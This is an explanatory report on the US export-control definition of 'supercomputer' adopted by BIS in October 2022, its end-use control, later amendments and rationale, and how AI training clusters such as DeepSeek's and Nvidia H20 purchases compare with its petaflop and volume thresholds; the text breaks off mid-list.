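# The October 2022 US export-control definition of "supercomputer"

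## What does the definition say, and what does it forbid?

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips and computers for use in supercomputers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces most export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, issued the restriction and added a definition of "supercomputer" to its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A computing system meets the definition if it has a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers) or 200 petaflops in single precision (32-bit numbers) within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is 10^15 floating-point operations per second, where each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

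The definition uses the units of scientific computing, where simulations often need 64-bit accuracy. It has no 16-bit threshold, although developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train their models mostly in 16-bit or lower-precision arithmetic, on clusters of many AI chips that share a fast network. In the preamble to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) nonetheless named AI applications, alongside nuclear weapons design, among its reasons for acting. Whether a given AI training cluster legally counts as a supercomputer depends on the exact terms of the definition, and the accompanying prohibition determines the consequences.

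### A chip control and an end-use control

BIS sorts the goods it controls into numbered classifications on the Commerce Control List. Its October 2022 rule added 3A090, for specified high-performance chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them, and required a license to send either to China. Under this chip control, the chip's specifications trigger the license requirement, whoever the buyer is. Section 744.23 of the EAR is an end-use control, so an item's intended use triggers the requirement. A company could sell a modest server processor to an office in Shanghai without a license, but would need one if the same processor was going into a supercomputer there.

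For supercomputers, BIS limited section 744.23 to two lists of items. One covers integrated circuits in classifications 3A001, 3A991, 4A994, 5A002, 5A004 and 5A992. The other covers computers, electronic assemblies and components in classifications 4A003, 4A004, 4A994, 5A002, 5A004 and 5A992. Neither list includes 3A090 or 4A090, for which exporters to China already needed a license. The lists include a good deal of ordinary hardware, such as items in 3A991 and 4A994, which BIS otherwise controls for anti-terrorism reasons that concern destinations such as Iran, Syria and North Korea. The end-use control therefore covers chips that are too slow for the chip control but that an operator could combine in large numbers. In 2025 the US government cited the risk of supercomputer use when it required licenses for Nvidia's H20 chip.

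One member of the public objected that even a standard laptop could need a license if someone "used" it in a supercomputer, because 5A992, a classification for products with encryption, was on the lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied to this and other comments in a second rule a year later, saying that the definition had clear technical parameters. It did not dispute the laptop example. The parameters for the machine are clear, but they do not shorten the lists of items.

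### What section 744.23 forbids

An exporter breaks the rule by sending a listed item without a license while having "knowledge" that it is destined for a supercomputer in China. Sending includes export from the United States, reexport from one foreign country to another, and transfer within a country. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, so an exporter with strong reasons for suspicion cannot use its failure to ask as a defense.

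How much an exporter must find out is less clear. A commenter pointed out that a Chinese operator could buy a machine below the threshold and quietly upgrade it later with another supplier's parts, leaving any signed statement about its use out of date. BIS replied that it expected companies to evaluate the information they receive in the normal course of business. It encouraged them to obtain end-use statements but did not expect one from every computer user in China. It also added warning signs to its compliance guidance, including customers known to make items for companies involved with supercomputers and customers that have announced plans to build one. If BIS sees an unacceptable risk, it can notify a company that a particular export needs a license, but a company that has received no such notice is still bound by the general rule.

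The activities listed in BIS's 2022 text are the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of a supercomputer located in or destined for China. The EAR's definition of "development" includes design. A further clause covers items that go into, or help to make, a component or piece of equipment for such a supercomputer. BIS had in mind a chip that goes into a server that goes into a supercomputer.

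BIS's 2023 answers on borderline cases are uneven. BIS confirmed that merely reselling a supercomputer is not one of the listed activities, although a reseller who knows of a violation may commit a separate offense. Networking equipment for a supercomputer maker's office network is outside the rule if it plays no part in those activities, but the exporter has to check. The answer on stand-alone data storage is hard to follow because BIS wrote that such equipment was not a computer or a component of one, but also that it counted as a "component" for the clause on parts.

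The control also restricts repairs to existing supercomputers. Exporters of replacement parts can often use a license exception, which lets them ship without applying for a license, but no exception applies to a supercomputer end use. When a commenter asked BIS to allow exceptions for equipment that had lawfully reached China before October 2022, BIS refused, saying that spare parts are important to keeping such equipment running and that it no longer wished to support its use. Even moving a faulty unit to a repair shop within China counts as a transfer, which needs its own license for end uses covered by this part of the EAR.

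The supercomputer provision depends on where the machine is located, whatever the nationality of its users, so a Chinese customer who rents time on a supercomputer in another country does not bring that machine under the provision. A commenter on the 2022 rule raised concerns about this kind of remote access, and BIS said it shared the concern and was still considering how to regulate it.

### Goods made outside the United States

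Many supercomputer parts are made in Asia, and US export rules do not ordinarily apply to goods made abroad. BIS therefore used a foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to foreign-made goods that depend on specified US technology. The supercomputer version, in section 734.9(i) of the EAR, has two conditions. First, the item must be the direct product of listed US technology or software, or come from a plant with at least one major component that is such a product. Second, there must be knowledge that the item will be used for a supercomputer in China, or for a part of one.

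When both conditions hold, the foreign item becomes "subject to the EAR", which means BIS has jurisdiction over it. Section 744.23, which BIS wrote in matching terms, then imposes the license requirement. A server maker in a third country that has never bought anything from an American company can therefore need a US license if the chips on its boards were made on a production line that relies on US tools and it knows where the servers are going.

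### Licenses and expected volume

BIS reviews applications under section 744.23 with a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to grant them. The 2022 rule contained an exception, but its preamble and regulatory text differ on the exception's scope. In the preamble, BIS described the presumption as applying to supercomputer items "except for certain end users in China" with headquarters in the United States or in a country in Country Groups A:5 or A:6, which consist mostly of US allies and partners. In the regulation, the exception covers only one of the chip-factory provisions, under which BIS promised to review applications for such companies case by case. The regulatory text is binding, so an American or Japanese firm running its own supercomputer in China faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese firm.

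The rule took effect in stages. The Bureau of Industry and Security's accompanying press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), lists 7 October 2022 as the effective date for the controls on chip-making equipment and 21 October 2022 for those on chips and supercomputers.

BIS estimated that the supercomputer provision would bring in five additional license applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new chip and computer classifications. BIS probably expected the provision to matter for only a few machines whose suppliers did not already need a license for another reason. A presumption of denial discourages applicants, as BIS acknowledged in a later rule, but it cannot explain the difference between the estimates because it also applied to most of the 1,600 applications.

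### Petaflops, peak and "system"

A machine passes the performance part of the test if it reaches either threshold. The two thresholds coincide for processors that handle 32-bit numbers exactly twice as fast as 64-bit numbers. If the processors' 32-bit speed is more than twice their 64-bit speed, the machine reaches 200 single-precision petaflops first, and it can qualify with very little double-precision capacity.

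Exporters have to measure a machine's "collective maximum theoretical compute capacity", which is the sum of the rated maximum speeds of all its processors. A machine with 4,000 processors, each rated at 25 double-precision teraflops, has a theoretical peak of 4,000 × 25 = 100,000 teraflops, or 100 petaflops. It meets the threshold even if real programs never get more than 60 petaflops out of it. The measure is practical because anyone with a specification sheet and a processor count can calculate it. The count is harder to get, since the operator knows it but a supplier of one component may not.

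The EAR already contained a measure of computer speed, Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts only operations on 64-bit or larger numbers. BIS did not use it in this definition. The definition's separate single-precision figure also covers machines that would have scored as slow on the older measure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the definitions chapter of the EAR, defines a "system" as any combination of equipment, parts, software and similar items "that operate together to perform a function". Ownership and labels do not matter, so a machine that a company calls a cloud region or an AI factory is legally a supercomputer if its parts work together and it meets the numerical thresholds. The definition does not specify whether the parts must actually operate together or only be able to, so it is less clear how the definition applies to a hall full of servers that run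 one large job on some days and hundreds of unrelated small ones on others.

### The envelope

The last element is the envelope, the physical volume within which the capacity is added up. BIS explained the figure of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters) in Note 1 to the definition, using a rack that measures 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. The arithmetic runs as follows:

- One rack fills 4 × 4 × 6.5 = 104 cubic feet.
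- The envelope holds 41,600 ÷ 104 = 400 racks.
- Each rack stands on 16 square feet, so 400 racks cover 6,400 square feet, a square 80 feet on a side.
- To reach 100 double-precision petaflops, the racks must average 100 ÷ 400 = 0.25 petaflops each. For the single-precision threshold the average is 0.5.

In effect, the definition sets a minimum density for large machines of about 2.4 double-precision teraflops per cubic foot. Smaller machines can also qualify, because the envelope is "41,600 ft3 or smaller", but they have to be denser. The examples below are hypothetical, use only the double-precision threshold, and assume racks of the size BIS uses with no gaps between them.

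| Racks | Petaflops per rack | Total petaflops | Volume (cubic feet) | Most petaflops in one envelope | Meets the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 41,600 | 100 | Yes |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 10,400 | 100 | Yes |
| 500 | 0.2 | 100 | 52,000 | 80 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 250 | 104,000 | 100 | Yes, if the envelope can be part of the machine |

The last row shows that the definition is ambiguous. It can mean that a 41,600-cubic-foot space within the machine must contain 100 petaflops, or that the whole machine must fit inside such a space. Under the second reading, an operator could avoid the control by building a larger machine, and the rule might not cover the largest supercomputers in China, even though BIS wrote it with exascale machines in mind. The first reading is the sensible one to adopt because it fits the rule's purpose much better, though neither note to the definition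 settles the question.

Under Note 1, the envelope can also include empty floor space between racks, and adjacent floors if a system occupies more than one. Wide aisles or a second storey therefore do not by themselves take a machine outside the definition, but the empty space counts toward the volume limit. If aisles take half the floor, only 200 racks fit, and they must average 0.5 double-precision petaflops each to meet the definition.

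### "Closely coupled" cores

BIS added a second note describing a typical supercomputer as having many racks, thousands of "closely coupled" compute cores working in parallel, high power consumption, and cooling equipment to match. According to the note, people use such machines for computationally intensive tasks "including scientific and engineering work". Someone could therefore argue that an AI training cluster is not a supercomputer, either because its chips are connected differently or because it isn't used for scientific work such as physics.

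BIS ruled out most of that argument in 2023. A commenter had asked whether "closely coupled" meant that all the hardware and software had to be linked and mutually dependent, and whether the type of connection mattered. BIS answered that Note 2 is a general statement about typical supercomputers and was "not intended to impose additional requirements" beyond the main definition. By "closely coupled" it meant that the cores are in the same location and communicate over a high-speed interconnect, such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. InfiniBand is specialized for high-performance computing, but Ethernet is standard in ordinary data centers, so a large cluster is unlikely to fall outside the definition because of its network. By the same logic, a system does not have to be used for science to meet the definition.

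BIS named one exclusion, for computers connected over the internet across long distances. The 41,600-cubic-foot envelope would produce nearly the same result without Note 2, since two halls in different cities do not fit inside it. A company that splits a training run between distant sites therefore has to test each site separately, and any one of them may still meet the definition.

### From the 2022 text to the current one

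The definition has not changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) text of section 772.1 as of 11 August 2026 has the same thresholds, volume and two notes, word for word. Section 744.23 has changed in several places, as BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* shows.

| | October 2022 | Current text |
|---|---|---|
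| Definition | 100 double-precision or 200 single-precision petaflops within 41,600 cubic feet | Identical |
| Items | Two lists of chips, computers and components | Same classifications |
| Activities | Development, production, "use", operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul, refurbishing | Same, without "use" |
| Location of the supercomputer | China | Macau or any destination in Country Group D:5 |
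| License exceptions | None | None for supercomputers |
| License review | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial, with presumption of approval for certain US and allied companies |

Dropping "use" made no practical difference, because the EAR define that word as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, all of which remain on the list.

The substantial change is to the location, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it in two steps. It first added Macau in an update to the original rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. Then, effective 17 November 2023, it replaced "China or Macau" with Macau and Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so a definition that BIS wrote with Chinese machines in mind now applies to supercomputers in all the listed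 countries.

The new review policy also resolves the old conflict between the preamble and the regulation. For both supercomputers and chip factories, BIS now presumes approval for end users headquartered in the United States or in Country Groups A:5 or A:6, unless an entity from Macau or a D:5 country holds a majority stake in them. BIS also reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made product outside the control would do the same job.

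The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 amendment, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), did not change the supercomputer paragraph. It allowed case-by-case licensing of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips for China. One of the conditions is that the applicant certifies that no end-use control prohibits the transaction.

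## Why did BIS measure petaflops within a volume?

BIS explained in 2022 why it wanted to restrict Chinese supercomputers, but not why it defined them by petaflops within 41,600 cubic feet. Any explanation of that choice is an inference from how supercomputers work, from older US export rules and from the machines China had already built.

### BIS's stated reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in the preamble to its 2022 rule that China was rapidly developing exascale computing (at least one exaflop, or 1,000 petaflops) and intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. BIS said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and was also using it in autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said China was also using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to track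 its citizens with AI surveillance tools.

BIS gave these reasons for the chip control and the supercomputer control together. It did not say which reasons justified a limit on whole machines, or why it set the threshold at 100 petaflops.

BIS had been more specific about individual institutions. In February 2015 it added four of them to the Entity List, its list of organizations to which exports need a license. They were the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university, and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. BIS said that NUDT had used American processors and boards to build the supercomputers Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which BIS believed were used in "nuclear explosive activities". It added five more organizations in June 2019 over exascale computing and military ties, and seven in April 2021, including the chip designer Phytium.

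The 2015 listings delayed Chinese supercomputing without stopping it. In 2016, the computer scientist Jack Dongarra summed up China's response in *International HPC Activities* as "Anything but from the US". NUDT had relied on Intel accelerators, chips that do most of a machine's arithmetic alongside its general-purpose processors. HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017) reported that NUDT spent about two years developing a replacement. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, kept 35,584 Intel processors, but the Chinese accelerators supplied about 87 of its planned 95 petaflops.

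Tianhe-2A suggests one reason to measure whole machines, though BIS did not give this reason itself. The supercomputer definition counts every chip's petaflops, wherever the chip comes from, so a machine can qualify even if most of its petaflops come from Chinese accelerators. BIS can then restrict the listed parts that the machine's builders still have to import.

### The Kendler briefing

Thea Kendler, then BIS's assistant secretary for export administration, came closest to explaining the threshold. At a public briefing on 13 October 2022, she told companies that the restrictions covered only computers capable of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits in a specified volume, "in other words, exascale supercomputers" (Kendler, 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*).

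Taken literally, that is wrong by a factor of ten, because 100 petaflops is a tenth of an exaflop. The briefing also left out the single-precision threshold, which matters most for AI machines.

Kendler may have been speaking loosely, or may have meant machines built as steps toward exascale. Dongarra told HPCwire that Tianhe-2A was one of three Chinese exascale prototypes. Dongarra also expected the United States to build a generation of roughly 100-petaflop machines and then reach an exaflop in the next generation.

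Another possible explanation is that BIS set the volume limit to cover exascale computers even when they are very spread out. Ten envelopes would hold 4,000 racks on 64,000 square feet of floor. A one-exaflop machine that fits into ten envelopes must have at least 100 petaflops in one of them, so it would meet the threshold if the envelope can be part of a larger machine. Neither the rule nor the briefing gives this explanation.

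Kendler also said that BIS had designed its measures to apply only to the most advanced chips and supercomputers "that exist today". This is doubtful for supercomputers, because a system had passed the 100-petaflop threshold six years before BIS adopted it. *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes China's TaihuLight as the first system in the world with a peak above 100 petaflops.

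### Why 64-bit speed matters for weapons

China's last announced nuclear test was in 1996, and designers who cannot test a full weapon rely more heavily on simulation. To simulate an explosion, a program divides space into a very large number of cells and calculates the pressure, temperature and motion in each one over many tiny time steps. Each step starts from the previous one's results, so rounding errors can build up.

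A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits and a 32-bit number about seven. AI training can use much less precise numbers, but the extra digits matter when a program subtracts two nearly equal values. If two pressures agree in their first six digits, 32-bit arithmetic leaves roughly one reliable digit in the answer, while 64-bit arithmetic leaves about ten.

Supercomputer rankings reflect the same need for accuracy. TOP500, the best-known ranking, orders machines by their measured speed on Linpack, a test that solves a large set of equations. The test runs in 64-bit (double-precision) arithmetic, according to HPC Challenge's *Base Results*. A threshold in double-precision petaflops therefore suits the weapons work BIS described and matches the figures supercomputer centers publish.

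Theoretical peak is a much weaker guide to what a machine can simulate. According to Dongarra, TaihuLight reached 93 petaflops on Linpack, 74 percent of its peak. It reached only 0.32 petaflops, about 0.3 percent of its peak, on HPCG, a test closer to many physical simulations because the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Two machines with the same peak can therefore differ greatly in their value to a weapons designer.

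### How a volume can stand in for tight coupling

In a simulation, each cell affects its neighbors, so processors handling neighboring cells have to exchange results at every step. A slow exchange can hold up the whole machine. A signal in optical fiber takes about 0.12 microseconds to cross 80 feet, the side of the square floor in BIS's 400-rack example, but about 5,000 microseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers. Network switches add their own delays and cannot offset the travel time over long distances. Computers in different cities may therefore be poor at simulations even if their combined peak performance is very high.

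A volume limit excludes these computers without requiring anyone to measure how well their processors communicate. BIS's 2023 replies show that it meant to exclude them. It plausibly chose the volume limit for this purpose, but that is an inference.

Volume is an imperfect measure of how tightly processors are coupled. A hall of unconnected servers can have as many petaflops per cubic foot as a supercomputer, and only the requirement that the parts form a "system" keeps it outside the definition. A tightly coupled machine can fall outside the definition if its processors are slow and take up too much space.

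The second case was already unlikely for new machines in 2022. Lomonosov-2, a supercomputer at Moscow State University, fit 515 teraflops into one rack of Intel and Nvidia chips, according to Dongarra. BIS's 400 racks need to average only 250 teraflops each. The volume therefore does little to separate advanced chips from ordinary ones, and mainly limits how far apart the parts can be.

### Earlier controls on computer speed

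US officials had controlled computer exports by speed long before 2022. In the 1990s they used composite theoretical performance, counted in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, exporting a computer to China required a license if it exceeded 2,000 MTOPS for a military buyer or 7,000 for a civilian one. The government kept raising its limits as ordinary computers became faster, and in 2002 it set the main limit for countries such as China at 190,000 MTOPS.

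In April 2006 BIS replaced this measure with adjusted peak performance (APP), which it counts in weighted teraflops:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is a processor's peak speed, in teraflops, for 64-bit additions and multiplications. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The threshold for China was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which non-vector processors reached at 0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 teraflops. The 2022 double-precision threshold is 40,000 times that speed.

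The APP rules also dealt with coupling, but by type of connection. Exporters had to add up the performance of processors that shared memory or worked together through specially designed hardware, but not of those joined only by a local area network or by links implemented in software. That distinction became harder to apply as builders assembled supercomputers from standard servers and commercial networks. BIS may have chosen a volume limit because it removed the need to sort networks into types. BIS later accepted both InfiniBand and Ethernet, which fits this explanation.

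The purpose of the measurement also changed. Under the earlier controls, exporters measured the computer they were selling. China now builds its own large machines, so foreign companies might never sell it a complete computer near the threshold. Under the 2022 rule, the speed of the finished machine determines whether the supplier of a small part needs a license. BIS also dropped the weights and added the single-precision threshold.

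### Does the threshold match China's own machines?

BIS may have chosen its numbers to fit particular Chinese supercomputers. In November 2016, TOP500 (2016) listed TaihuLight with a peak of 125.4 petaflops and Tianhe-2A, before its upgrade, with 54.9. HPCwire reported a planned peak of 94.97 petaflops for the upgraded Tianhe-2A, but the finished machine reached 100.7, barely above the threshold BIS later set.

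Less is public about China's exascale machines. *New Sunway*, an online profile of one of them, reports about 107,500 processors and a single-precision speed of 1.2 exaflops on a scientific program. It estimates 105 cabinets by assuming that the builders reused TaihuLight's cabinet design.

The table compares these machines with the definition. The volumes are estimates based on 104 cubic feet per cabinet, the size of BIS's example rack, and exclude aisles, storage and cooling.

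| Machine | Speed (petaflops) | Cabinets | Estimated volume (cubic feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS threshold | 100 double-precision or 200 single-precision, peak | 400 in BIS's example | 41,600 |
| Sunway TaihuLight | 125.4 double-precision, peak | 40 | 4,160 |
| Tianhe-2A, finished | 100.7 double-precision, peak | – | – |
| New Sunway | 1,200 single-precision, measured | 105 (assumed) | 10,920 |

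TaihuLight easily meets the definition. The whole machine would just fit within the envelope even if each cabinet and its surroundings took up ten times the volume of BIS's rack. It qualifies only on double precision, because its processors are no faster at 32 bits than at 64 and its single-precision peak is also about 125 petaflops. New Sunway qualifies on single precision alone if the cabinet estimate is even roughly right.

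Tianhe-2A is less certain to meet the definition. The original Tianhe-2 occupied about 720 square meters (7,750 square feet), more than the 6,400 square feet in BIS's example. If Tianhe-2A's petaflops were spread evenly over 7,750 square feet, 6,400 square feet would hold only about 83 of them. The processors may stand closer together than the storage and network cabinets, so Tianhe-2A could still meet the definition. But this rough estimate makes it less likely that BIS took the volume from that machine.

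The performance threshold is a better match, since it lies just below the peaks of China's two fastest publicly ranked machines. But 100 is also a round number, and BIS could have chosen it without a particular computer in mind. The volume looks like the product of round numbers too, with 400 racks on a floor 80 feet square. BIS did not say how it derived the figure of 41,600 cubic feet in the rule, in Kendler's briefing or in its 2023 replies on the definition.

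### Is the threshold too easy to reach?

The commenter on the 2022 rule who raised the laptop example also wrote that reaching the threshold "is not difficult" and asked BIS to identify the items of real concern. BIS replied by citing the preamble on the dangers posed by computers at this level, but did not address how easily an operator could reach the threshold.

The 100-petaflop threshold would have been hard to reach in 2016. TaihuLight used 40,960 processors and cost about $280 million, including the building and software, according to Dongarra. Reaching 100 petaflops takes about 32,700 processors at TaihuLight's 3.06 teraflops each, but only 4,000 at 25 teraflops each. Faster chips make a fixed threshold easier to meet, which is why the government repeatedly raised its older limits. BIS has not changed this one since 2022, so the objection has grown stronger.

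BIS's replies do not identify the companies or industry groups that held these views. One commenter asked for a public list of known supercomputer sites, which would have spared suppliers from working out each customer's petaflops. BIS answered that it would keep adding supercomputer organizations to the Entity List. This only partly helps suppliers, because the end-use control also applies to organizations not on the list, as Kendler told companies in 2022.

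Another commenter wanted BIS to exclude low-level goods from its foreign direct product rules, including those it controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. BIS refused, saying that many such items "may be technology level agnostic", apparently meaning that simple parts can be useful in advanced machines. This answers the laptop example better than BIS's reply to the critic did, although it defends the control's breadth without narrowing it.

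The volume limit also makes the definition harder for suppliers to apply, because a customer may announce how fast its computer is without saying how much space it fills. Kendler advised companies to ask BIS for guidance when they had public information about a computer's petaflops but not its floor space.

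## Which AI training clusters meet the definition?

The definition does not mention AI, and BIS did not define AI elsewhere in the rule. When a company asked in 2022 which parameters of AI BIS had considered, Kendler replied that the controls used the technical parameters of the chip and were "not tied to a definition of Artificial Intelligence". An AI training cluster therefore qualifies based on the space its chips fill and their speed on 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, although that speed matters little for training.

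### Training in 16 bits

Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers by small amounts, and it tolerates rounding errors that would spoil a simulation. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes bfloat16, a 16-bit format introduced by Google, as the standard choice for this work. It covers the same range as a 32-bit format with less precision, so each number takes half the memory and chips can multiply it faster. Developers usually combine 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. On Nvidia's A100 chip, this can make training up to 2.5 times as fast as using 32 bits throughout.

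Nvidia rates its H100 at about 989 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic but only 67 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the speed that counts toward the threshold is about 7 percent of the speed that matters most in training. AI clusters can still qualify because their chips also have 32-bit and often 64-bit circuits, which count even if nobody uses them. A cluster of any size built only from chips without either kind of circuit would fall outside the definition.

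### Counting the chips

To test a cluster, divide each threshold by the chip's rated speed, then check whether that many chips fit into the envelope. For the A100, which Nvidia rates at 19.5 teraflops in 32 bits and 9.7 in 64 bits, the calculation is:

- Single precision: 200,000 teraflops ÷ 19.5 = 10,257 chips.
- Double precision: 100,000 teraflops ÷ 9.7 = 10,310 chips.
- With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, 10,257 chips fill 321 racks.
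- At 104 cubic feet each, the size of BIS's example rack, 321 racks fill 33,384 cubic feet.

The chips fit only if the racks stand side by side without aisles. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, worked out a more realistic layout for a similar cluster, with about 180 cubic feet per rack including aisles. The envelope then holds 231 racks and 7,392 A100s, which reach only 144 single-precision petaflops. An A100 cluster with this spacing would stay below both thresholds however many chips it had, unless faster circuits on the chip also count.

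A cluster needs far fewer of the later chips to reach the thresholds. The table uses Nvidia's ratings. "Tensor cores" are circuits that specialize in multiplying blocks of numbers, and some can do so at 64-bit precision.

| Chip | 32-bit teraflops | Chips for 200 petaflops | 64-bit teraflops | Chips for 100 petaflops | 64-bit teraflops on tensor cores | Chips for 100 petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
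| A100 | 19.5 | 10,257 | 9.7 | 10,310 | 19.5 | 5,129 |
| H100 | 67 | 2,986 | 34 | 2,942 | 67 | 1,493 |
| H800 | 67 | 2,986 | 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| H20 | 44 | 4,546 | 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 80 | 2,500 | 40 | 2,500 | 40 | 2,500 |

Nvidia made the H800 and H20 chips for China, with almost no double-precision (64-bit) speed. A cluster would need 100,000 of them to meet the double-precision threshold, so in practice these clusters qualify through the single-precision threshold.

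### Do tensor cores count?

Counting 64-bit tensor cores halves the number of A100s or H100s needed. It also brings A100 clusters back within the definition, because the 5,129 chips needed fill 161 racks, which take up about 29,000 cubic feet including aisles. It makes no difference for the other three chips.

A larger uncertainty concerns TF32, an Nvidia format for tensor cores. TF32 takes in 32-bit numbers but uses only 19 of the bits when it multiplies them, which leaves about three reliable decimal digits instead of seven. It then adds up the results in 32 bits. If TF32 counts as single precision, the numbers needed for 200 petaflops fall to:

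- 1,283 A100s, at 156 teraflops each
- about 405 H100s or H800s, at about 495 teraflops each
- 2,703 H20s, at 74 teraflops each
- 160 B200s, at about 1,250 teraflops each

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not settled either question. Its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) does not cover how to count a supercomputer's petaflops. Its 2023 replies on the definition do not mention tensor cores, and the BIS text in force in August 2026 adds no counting instructions.

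The case for including 64-bit tensor cores is strong. They do genuine 64-bit arithmetic, and a machine's "maximum theoretical compute capacity" would naturally include its fastest 64-bit circuits. TF32 is a weaker fit for the words "single-precision (32-bit)", because most of the extra precision is dropped before the multiplication. But the term is used loosely, and Gupta and colleagues describe the A100's 156 teraflops as its speed for "float32 operations on tensor cores".

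In the notes to classification 3A090, the chip control, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told exporters to include tensor operations and to ignore the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for sparse matrices, in which many entries are zero. An exporter could argue that BIS would have written the same notes for supercomputers if it wanted tensor cores to count. BIS could answer that the word "maximum" in the supercomputer definition needed no explanation.

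Applying the chip control's notes to the supercomputer definition would not fully settle the question. In 2022 BIS defined the length of an operation as that of its longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and add the results in 32 bits, so under that rule even ordinary training arithmetic might count as 32-bit, and 1,352 H20s would then be enough to meet the definition. In 2023 BIS changed the note so that only the inputs to the multiplication determine the length, but the revised note, like the original, applies only to the chip control.

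### Racks and floor space

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system puts 72 Blackwell chips into one rack with a capacity of about 5.8 single-precision petaflops. Reaching 200 petaflops takes 35 of these racks, fewer than a tenth of the 400 in BIS's example. Without aisles, they would fill about 3,600 cubic feet. If TF32 performance counted toward the threshold, three racks would meet the definition.

An operator could try to escape the definition by spreading the racks out. Each NVL72 rack would need about 1,200 cubic feet to keep every 41,600-cubic-foot space below 200 petaflops. At BIS's rack height of 6.5 feet, that is 184 square feet of floor. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 139 racks, so it would need a floor about 160 feet square instead of roughly 60 feet square. The operator would pay for a larger building and longer cables, but training would hardly slow down, because a signal crosses 160 feet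 of optical fiber in about a quarter of a microsecond.

Clusters of slower chips need less extra space to stay below the threshold. A rack of 32 H20 chips has 1.4 single-precision petaflops and would need about 290 cubic feet, instead of the 180 in the Institute for Progress layout. With 16 chips per rack, 180 cubic feet would be enough, unless TF32 performance counts toward the threshold.

Spacing racks apart to avoid the definition works only if the empty floor space between them must count toward the volume. BIS wrote only that the envelope "may include" that space, so it might also be able to measure around the racks alone.

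The chip control requires a license for Blackwell chips going to China, whether or not they are for a supercomputer. For a Chinese cluster that already has these chips, the supercomputer definition therefore matters mainly for other parts, such as general-purpose processors.

### DeepSeek's clusters

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has documented two systems that are close to the definition's threshold. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, began building the first, Fire-Flyer 2, in 2021, and DeepSeek's engineers said in 2024 that it had 10,000 A100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the second, a cluster with 2,048 H800s. The table gives peak performance for the AI chips alone.

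| Cluster | Ordinary 32-bit petaflops | Ordinary 64-bit petaflops | 64-bit petaflops with tensor cores | TF32 petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200, if TF32 counts |
| Fire-Flyer 2 (10,000 A100s) | 195 | 97 | 195 | 1,560 |
| V3 cluster (2,048 H800s) | 137 | 2 | 2 | about 1,010 |

Without counting tensor cores, Fire-Flyer 2's GPUs fall short of both thresholds by 3 percent or less. The machine's actual shortfall may be smaller, because the definition also counts general-purpose processors. Fire-Flyer 2 has 1,250 servers with eight A100s each, so the GPU shortfall per server is 2.4 double-precision teraflops or 4 single-precision teraflops. A pair of server processors can supply roughly that much. The choice of those processors and the layout of the hall could therefore decide whether Fire-Flyer 2 is a supercomputer. If 64-bit tensor cores count, about half the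 machine is enough to reach the double-precision threshold.

Suppliers who shipped A100s for Fire-Flyer 2 before the end-use control took effect in October 2022 could not have violated it by doing so, but the control could still apply to parts they sent later.

According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023, and the US government told it to stop exporting the chip that October. The end-use control, which dates from October 2022, was therefore in force the whole time Nvidia could sell H800s to China, even though the chip control did not yet cover them.

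The Institute for Progress argued in 2025 that the V3 cluster was likely in breach, but it did not show the calculation. The chips' ordinary 32-bit speed does not support the claim. Each of the 2,048 chips would need to supply about 98 teraflops for the cluster to reach 200 petaflops, and Nvidia rates the H800 at 67. The cluster qualifies if TF32 counts. It could also qualify if it had at least 938 more H800s than the 2,048 DeepSeek used for V3.

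### Tencent and the H20

The Institute for Progress made a fuller argument about the Chinese technology company Tencent. It was writing about reported orders worth $16 billion from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for H20s, which it estimated at 1.33 million chips. The H20 was too slow for the chip control, but it fell within classification 3A991 or 4A994, both on the supercomputer lists. The argument then had three steps:

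1. Using TF32 speed, 2,703 H20s reach the single-precision threshold.
2. To stay below it, the buyers would have to divide their order among at least 494 separate clusters, although large clusters are more efficient for training.
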